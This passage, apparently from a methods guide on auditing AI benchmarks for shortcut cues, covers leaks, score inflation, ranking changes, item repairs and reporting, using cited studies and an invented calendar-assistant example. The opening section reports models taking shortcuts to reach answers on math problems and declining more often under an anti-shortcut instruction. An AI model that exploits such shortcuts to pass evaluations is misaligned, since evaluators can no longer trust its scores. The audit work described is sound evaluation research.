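| Correct answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Correct answers without a shortcut | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Solutions with a shortcut, right or wrong | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

The 8.2-point fall in correct answers isn't inflation as the formula defines it, because the items stayed the same while the models' behaviour changed, including their willingness to answer. Correct answers that used a shortcut fell from 6.8% to 2.0%, which accounts for 4.8 points. The other 3.4 points came from answers that the panel had no objection to, so the instruction seems to have deterred the models from attempting some problems that they could solve without a shortcut.

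The instruction can also fail completely for some cues, because it works only if the model recognises that it is taking a shortcut and stops. A model told to reason carefully about Priya's request would still read the sentence saying she hadn't been clear.

People can also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers nearby. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaced the derivation they expected, but many people would call it a sensible way to find six primes. The panel of judges also missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified and objected to 17% of the solutions that the experts had accepted.

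The check can still show whether a model needed the shortcut. On competition-level mathematics, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct answers without a shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models could evidently solve some of those problems properly but had used the shortcut anyway, so subtracting every shortcut answer from the score would have understated what they could do. An auditor using this method should add a control prompt that sets an equally strict rule about something harmless, such as layout, and that also allows the model to decline.

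### Inflated scores and changed rankings

A leak can raise every score without changing the models' ranking. The clinical agents gained about 7 points from hindsight and missing history combined, and only one pair of the six changed places. When Balepur and colleagues dropped the items with shortcuts, BenchMarker's ranking of ten models stayed the same, and the top score moved from 87.8% to 87.7%. But dropping badly written items moved some models by up to two places.

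Rankings change when a cue helps one model more than another and their scores are close. Suppose the model with 70.3% on the calendar set has a rival with 67.0%. If the rival makes little use of the giveaway sentence and loses only 2 points without it, it scores 65.0%, ahead of the first model's 62.5%. Turning off the leak in Bench2Drive's controller had this kind of effect, lowering UniAD's score by more than 30 points and VAD's by almost nothing.

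The scores in Ren and colleagues also change order when shortcut answers get no credit. These are the six most accurate of their eleven models:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% |

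GPT-5.5 drops from first place to third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. Part of Gemini's rise may come from the judging. Gemini was one of the three judges and didn't judge its own work, so its solutions counted as shortcuts only if both other judges objected. For most other models, two objections out of three were enough. The right-hand column also relies on the assumption that a model would have failed every problem on which it took a shortcut, which is probably too harsh based on the competition results.

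Whether an error in the ranking or in the score itself matters depends on how people use the score. A company choosing between two assistants needs to know which is better, and can tolerate both scores being 8 points too high. A company that will let an assistant cancel meetings unsupervised once it reaches 65% needs an accurate score, so an inflated 70.3% would mislead it even if every rival's score were inflated by the same amount. To compare models, the auditor should run the edited items on all of them and report an interval for the difference in inflation between each pair with close scores.

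## Repairing the set and reporting the audit

Once an auditor knows how much a cue inflates the score, there are five main ways to handle the items, and most repairs combine several of them.

| Repair | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the items | Few items have the cue, or nobody can edit it out | The remaining items may differ in kind or difficulty |
| Edit the items | The cue sits in one sentence or option | The edit may change the right answer or add a new cue |
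| Balance the cue across answers | The cue is a feature that has to stay, such as a name | A combination of features may still reveal the answer |
| Change the answer format | The options give the answer away | Grading becomes harder |
| Rebuild the set | The cue comes from the way people wrote or collected the items | It costs the most, and the new items may repeat the fault |

### Deleting items

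Deleting the affected items is quick and can't introduce mistakes into the text, but it can change what the benchmark measures. Suppose asking is correct for 220 of the 500 calendar items, including all 150 with the giveaway sentence. Dropping those 150 would leave only 70 "ask" items out of 350, so the set would mostly test when to cancel or refuse. Cutting only the giveaway sentence keeps all 500 items.

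Any deletion can move the score, so the auditor should compare it with deleting the same number of items at random. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, did this with VSI-Bench, which asks about sizes, distances and positions in videos of rooms. Many answers were predictable without the video. More than half of the counting questions, for example, had the answer "2". The researchers wrote filters based on such answer statistics, which removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). They then tested a video model that they had trained on similar questions:

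| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Filtered | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing 54% of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the wider gap came from which questions the filters removed. The filters widened the gap a lot only for the two models that had scored highest without the video.

The filters also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Because of changes like this, Brown and colleagues released the result as a separate benchmark, not a replacement. They also recommend deleting questions in batches and rerunning the baselines after each one. If an auditor deletes most of the questions with the answer "2", for instance, "3" may become the best guess.

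### Filtering out whatever models can solve

Many benchmark builders delete items that a model can solve from partial input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined similar filtering with edits in *MedQA-MM*. They audited six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images, then kept 1,000 (22.6%) of the 4,432 items in three of them. They selected for difficulty and dependence on the image, and filtered or repaired items with cues.

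| What the models received | Six original sets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |
| Question text and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Everything | 62.63% | 26.59% |

The 5.21% in the second row is too low to indicate success. Guessing would get between 20% and 26% on the three source sets. Missing a cue doesn't by itself explain a score so far below that, so something else is steering the model to wrong answers.

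Deleting the items a model answers correctly can lower its score even if the set contains no cue. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 cue-free items with four options each and gets 250 right. If the builders delete those 250, the model will score zero on the rest as long as it repeats its answers. The remaining items are no better than before, and another guesser would still get about 25% of them right. If the set did contain a cue that the first model missed, the deletion would barely change the score of a model that exploits it.

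Selection probably also explains why models in the last two rows did slightly better without the question text than with it. Adding the text to the options raised accuracy by 24 points on the original sets but lowered it by 7 on MedQA-MM. The selection process seems to have favoured items whose text suggests a wrong answer. Such items can still be a good test of reading the image, since the text misleads anyone who ignores the image. But models that were given the image as well scored only 26.59%, barely better than guessing.

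Wang and colleagues investigated the oddity by using a language model to classify 300 sampled errors. It marked the question text as a contributing factor in 32 of them, and medical experts who checked 100 of the 300 classifications agreed with 92%. In a separate sample of 70 errors, the experts attributed 29 to faults in the item or its data, more than to any other cause. Faulty items are a serious risk when a set keeps only what models get wrong, because good models fail items with wrong answer keys. The researchers call the set "shortcut-mitigated" and say that it isn't free of shortcuts.

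Filtering with models can also be unfair to the models that did the filtering. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose four models vote, and an item stays if fewer than half of them solve it. When exactly one of the other three solves an item, it stays only if model A fails it. A therefore scores zero on every surviving item that its vote decided. In archived results for the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, Li found that the penalty carried over to a different prompt format. Filling half the panel with one family of models also put that family's other members at a small disadvantage.

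When filtering pushes every model's accuracy towards chance, a few items could change a model's rank. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that after filtering with the strongest model, all the models tested on SNLI scored between about 35% and 45%.

A filter may miss cues that later models can use. HellaSwag used classifiers to find and replace wrong endings that were too easy to spot, yet later models could still do well from the options alone. As with NAVSIM and the cleaned TruthfulQA, the auditor needs partial-input scores from models that took no part in the filtering, preferably ones trained to look for cues.

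### Editing items

Editing keeps the item, and the paired versions also supply the evidence about inflation. In MedThinkVQA, one of the sets in the medical audit, the correct option was the longest in 38.5% of items, although each had five options. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options without touching the correct one. They kept an edit only if a wrong option ended up at least five characters longer than the correct one and the medical meaning stayed the same. They treated two other cues in a similar way. The results are averages over 17 model set-ups, each of which answered every version 20 times:

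| Cue removed | Pairs | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.6 points | −7.6 to −5.6 |
| Wrong options contain words like "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.5 points | −5.2 to −1.8 |
| Only the correct option specifies a place, source or similar detail | 101 | −4.8 points | −5.9 to −3.7 |

These changes apply only to the edited items, not to a whole benchmark.

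In the length test, models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. General confusion would have made them choose both kinds more often. The new wording may still have made the lengthened options more plausible, which would exaggerate the effect of length. The researchers also ran a reverse test, in which they shortened the correct option and showed models only the options. Models chose the correct option 6.8 points less often.

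This repair can create a new cue. If a team lengthened a wrong option in every item, the correct one would never be the longest, and a model could rule out the longest option. A better repair would be to choose at random which option should be longest, so that the correct one is longest in about a fifth of five-option items.

People still need to check the edits. Medical experts reviewed 150 of them, judged 142 valid and raised minor concerns about 8. They found that 91 clearly reduced the cue, 57 partly reduced it and 2 did not reduce it.

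The researchers found 65 items in which text in the image revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, and judged that only 15 could be edited directly. In nine other items, a visible device or surgical material, such as a tube or an implant, revealed the diagnosis or treatment. Editing it out would have changed the medical evidence, so they recommend dropping those items.

### Balancing the cue across answers

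Balancing leaves the cue in place but makes it useless, because each feature appears equally often with each gold action. Four calendar items are enough to show how it works:

| Message | Calendar has two meetings with Dana and one with Omar | Calendar has one meeting with Dana and two with Omar |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my meeting with Dana" | Ask | Cancel |
| "Cancel my meeting with Omar" | Cancel | Ask |

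Each message appears once with each action, and so does each calendar. A model that sees only the message must give the same answer to both items that share it, so it can't get more than half of the items right. The same limit applies to a model that sees only the calendar.

Shu and Lin (2026), in *Governed Deduction*, used half of this design and found out why it needs the other half. Their items ask whether a database user may run a query under a written access policy. They made 4,461 pairs in which the query and the policy were identical, but one user had permission and the other didn't. They then trained three simple text classifiers:

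| What the classifier saw | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Query and policy | 50% | 50% |
| Request with the user's name | 100% | 50% |
| Everything | 99.19% | 50% |

The pairing blocked any cue in the query or the policy, but not the cue in the users' names. In the first version, the permitted user was always called User_1 and the refused one was always User_2, User_3 or User_4. Without the middle row, the 99.19% would have looked like excellent reasoning about policies. Shu and Lin corrected this by shuffling the four names separately for each policy, using the same shuffle in the request and the policy so that the two still matched. The correction did not change the labels, which were already right and came from a program that applied the policies.

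On the corrected set, all three classifiers answered "permit" to all 1,856 test items, which scores exactly 50%, as any constant answer would on a balanced set. This result is informative mainly because the same kind of classifier had easily found the names in the first version, which accidentally served as a positive control. The classifiers only counted words and word pairs, so they had no direct way to match a name in the request to the same name in the policy. A stronger model might find a cue they missed in some combination of the request and the policy.

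A rule-based solver that applied the policies got 100% on the corrected items. This check belongs in any repair, because a fall to chance could also mean the repair made the items unanswerable. Shu and Lin add that once a team has studied the failures on a test set, it needs a fresh one for its next claim.

Balancing works best when the builders can generate items freely, because nobody can supply a matching case on demand for a real bug report or patient record. Balancing also changes how common each action is. Half of the items above require a question, while a real assistant might need to ask one time in fifty, so a balanced set can't show how often the assistant would ask unnecessary questions in practice.

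### Keeping cues out of new items

A team that rebuilds a set can hide the answers from whoever writes the questions. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests whether agents find the right evidence in a simulated company's records. A program works out each answer from a log of events. A language model then words the question without access to the answer, using only details such as the person, the date and the type of event. Checks reject questions that contain the answer, a document's identifier or a phrase that hints at what should have happened. If the model's questions keep failing these checks, the program uses a fixed template. The program also limits how many questions involve the same person or type of event.

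Flynt then gave the 96 questions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, once with search tools and once with no records at all. These are its answer scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Question | Without records | With search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Could this person have known? | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Would the outcome have changed? | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Did an expected event happen? | 0.487 | 0.359 |

The agent did no better with the evidence than without it on two of the three types, and only trivially better on the other. Flynt attributes much of the no-records score on the first two types to regularities in phrasing, which would mean that some cues had survived the precautions. But the agent also used its tools badly, and in one case never opened the page that answered the question. With one model and so few questions, the scores can't separate the effect of leaky wording from that of poor searching. A word-count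 classifier trained on the questions alone would help, since it doesn't depend on how well the agent searches.

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) had to hide which of several groups of equivalent tools was working. Only one group works at a time, and it changes without warning, so the agent is supposed to notice the change from failed calls. Ye scanned every user message for banned words associated with particular groups, and screened the tool descriptions and instructions for comparisons between the groups. Ye also varied the order of the tools between runs, so that a model that tended to try the first tool wouldn't always favour the same group.

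A scan like this catches wording that identifies the right tool, but other wording can still affect the score. In a separate experiment, Ye described the groups either as competing providers or as complementary parts of one service. Neither description revealed which group was working, so both passed the checks. Yet with five groups available, GPT-5.5 used all five per turn under the complementary description and about one under the competing description. Evaluators should therefore publish even neutral wording, because another team's equally neutral version could give different scores.

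### Replacing the list of options

If the answer options give the answer away, benchmark builders can remove the options. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) object to fixed lists of options in *Condesion-Bench* because models can do well by eliminating implausible choices. In their benchmark, a model invests in any of fifteen large companies for one day and chooses how many shares of each to buy. Each of the 251 items has three conditions, such as leaving out healthcare companies, buying only shares that rose the day before, or staying within a budget.

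Grading is then much harder. There may be a huge number of valid answers, and an exact match with the best one would be rare and would say nothing about near misses. Hwang and colleagues therefore use the day's closing prices to find the most and least profitable valid answers, and place the model's answer between them:

quality = (model's profit − lowest profit) / (highest profit − lowest profit)

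If the worst valid choice loses $200, the best earns $300 and the model's earns $100, the quality is 300/500, or 0.6.

The quality score covers only valid answers, meaning those that meet all the conditions, so it can make a weak model look better than it is. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid answers on 11% of items, and the researchers attribute its high score to a few easy cases. GPT-5 gave valid answers on 89%, so its average covers many more items, including harder ones. Quality scores should appear next to the share of valid answers, and a fair comparison would use only the items on which both models gave a valid answer.

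Hindsight also now affects the grading instead of the item. The model sees only information from before the market opened, as the decision-time test requires, but the best answer depends on prices that nobody knew then, so a sensible choice can score poorly on an unlucky day. Averaging over 251 days reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The average score of random valid portfolios would be a useful baseline.

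An open format for Priya's assistant would remove the cue that asking is possible, though some replies would be harder to classify. "Which meeting do you mean?" is clearly a question, but "I'll cancel the 10:00 unless you object" is ambiguous. The builders would have to write a rule for such replies and check how consistently people apply it.

### What to report

A reader should be able to see what the auditor looked for and how much each finding mattered. The right-hand column fills in a report for the calendar set, with invented figures that continue the earlier example:

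| What to report | Calendar set |
|---|---|
| The claim that the score should support | The assistant can tell from a calendar whether a request is ambiguous |
| Each cue tested, including those that made no difference | A sentence saying that the request is unclear |
| How often the cue occurs | 150 of 500 items (30%) |
| What the search may have missed | Readers found no leak in 60 of the other 350 items, so up to about 5% could still have one |
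| Constant baseline | 44% for always asking |
| Partial-input score, before and after repair | 63% and 45% with the calendar hidden |
| Paired result on the items with the cue | Accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, with 45 answers changing from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right |
| Placebo result | Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% |
| Inflation, with its interval | 7.2 points after allowing for the placebo (4.7 to 9.7) |
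| Items removed and edited | None removed, 150 edited |
| Check that the answers still hold | People who hadn't seen the originals confirmed all 150 gold actions |
| Full score, before and after repair | 70.3% and 62.5% |

Partial-input scores are most useful when the auditor reports one for each field. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested two models choosing among six actions. Both scored 100% with the whole item and 100% with a single decisive field, but neither scored above 21% with any other partial version. Jia also states that the decisive field contains the code for the action. A perfect score on these items may therefore require little more than copying.

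Wang and colleagues recommend recording each item's source, the fields the model saw, the cues the audit flagged, any repairs, and whether an expert has approved the result. If the original wording is also kept, another team can run its own model on both versions. The repaired set should have a new version number so that nobody compares one model's 70.3% on the old items with another's 65.0% on the new ones and picks the wrong model.
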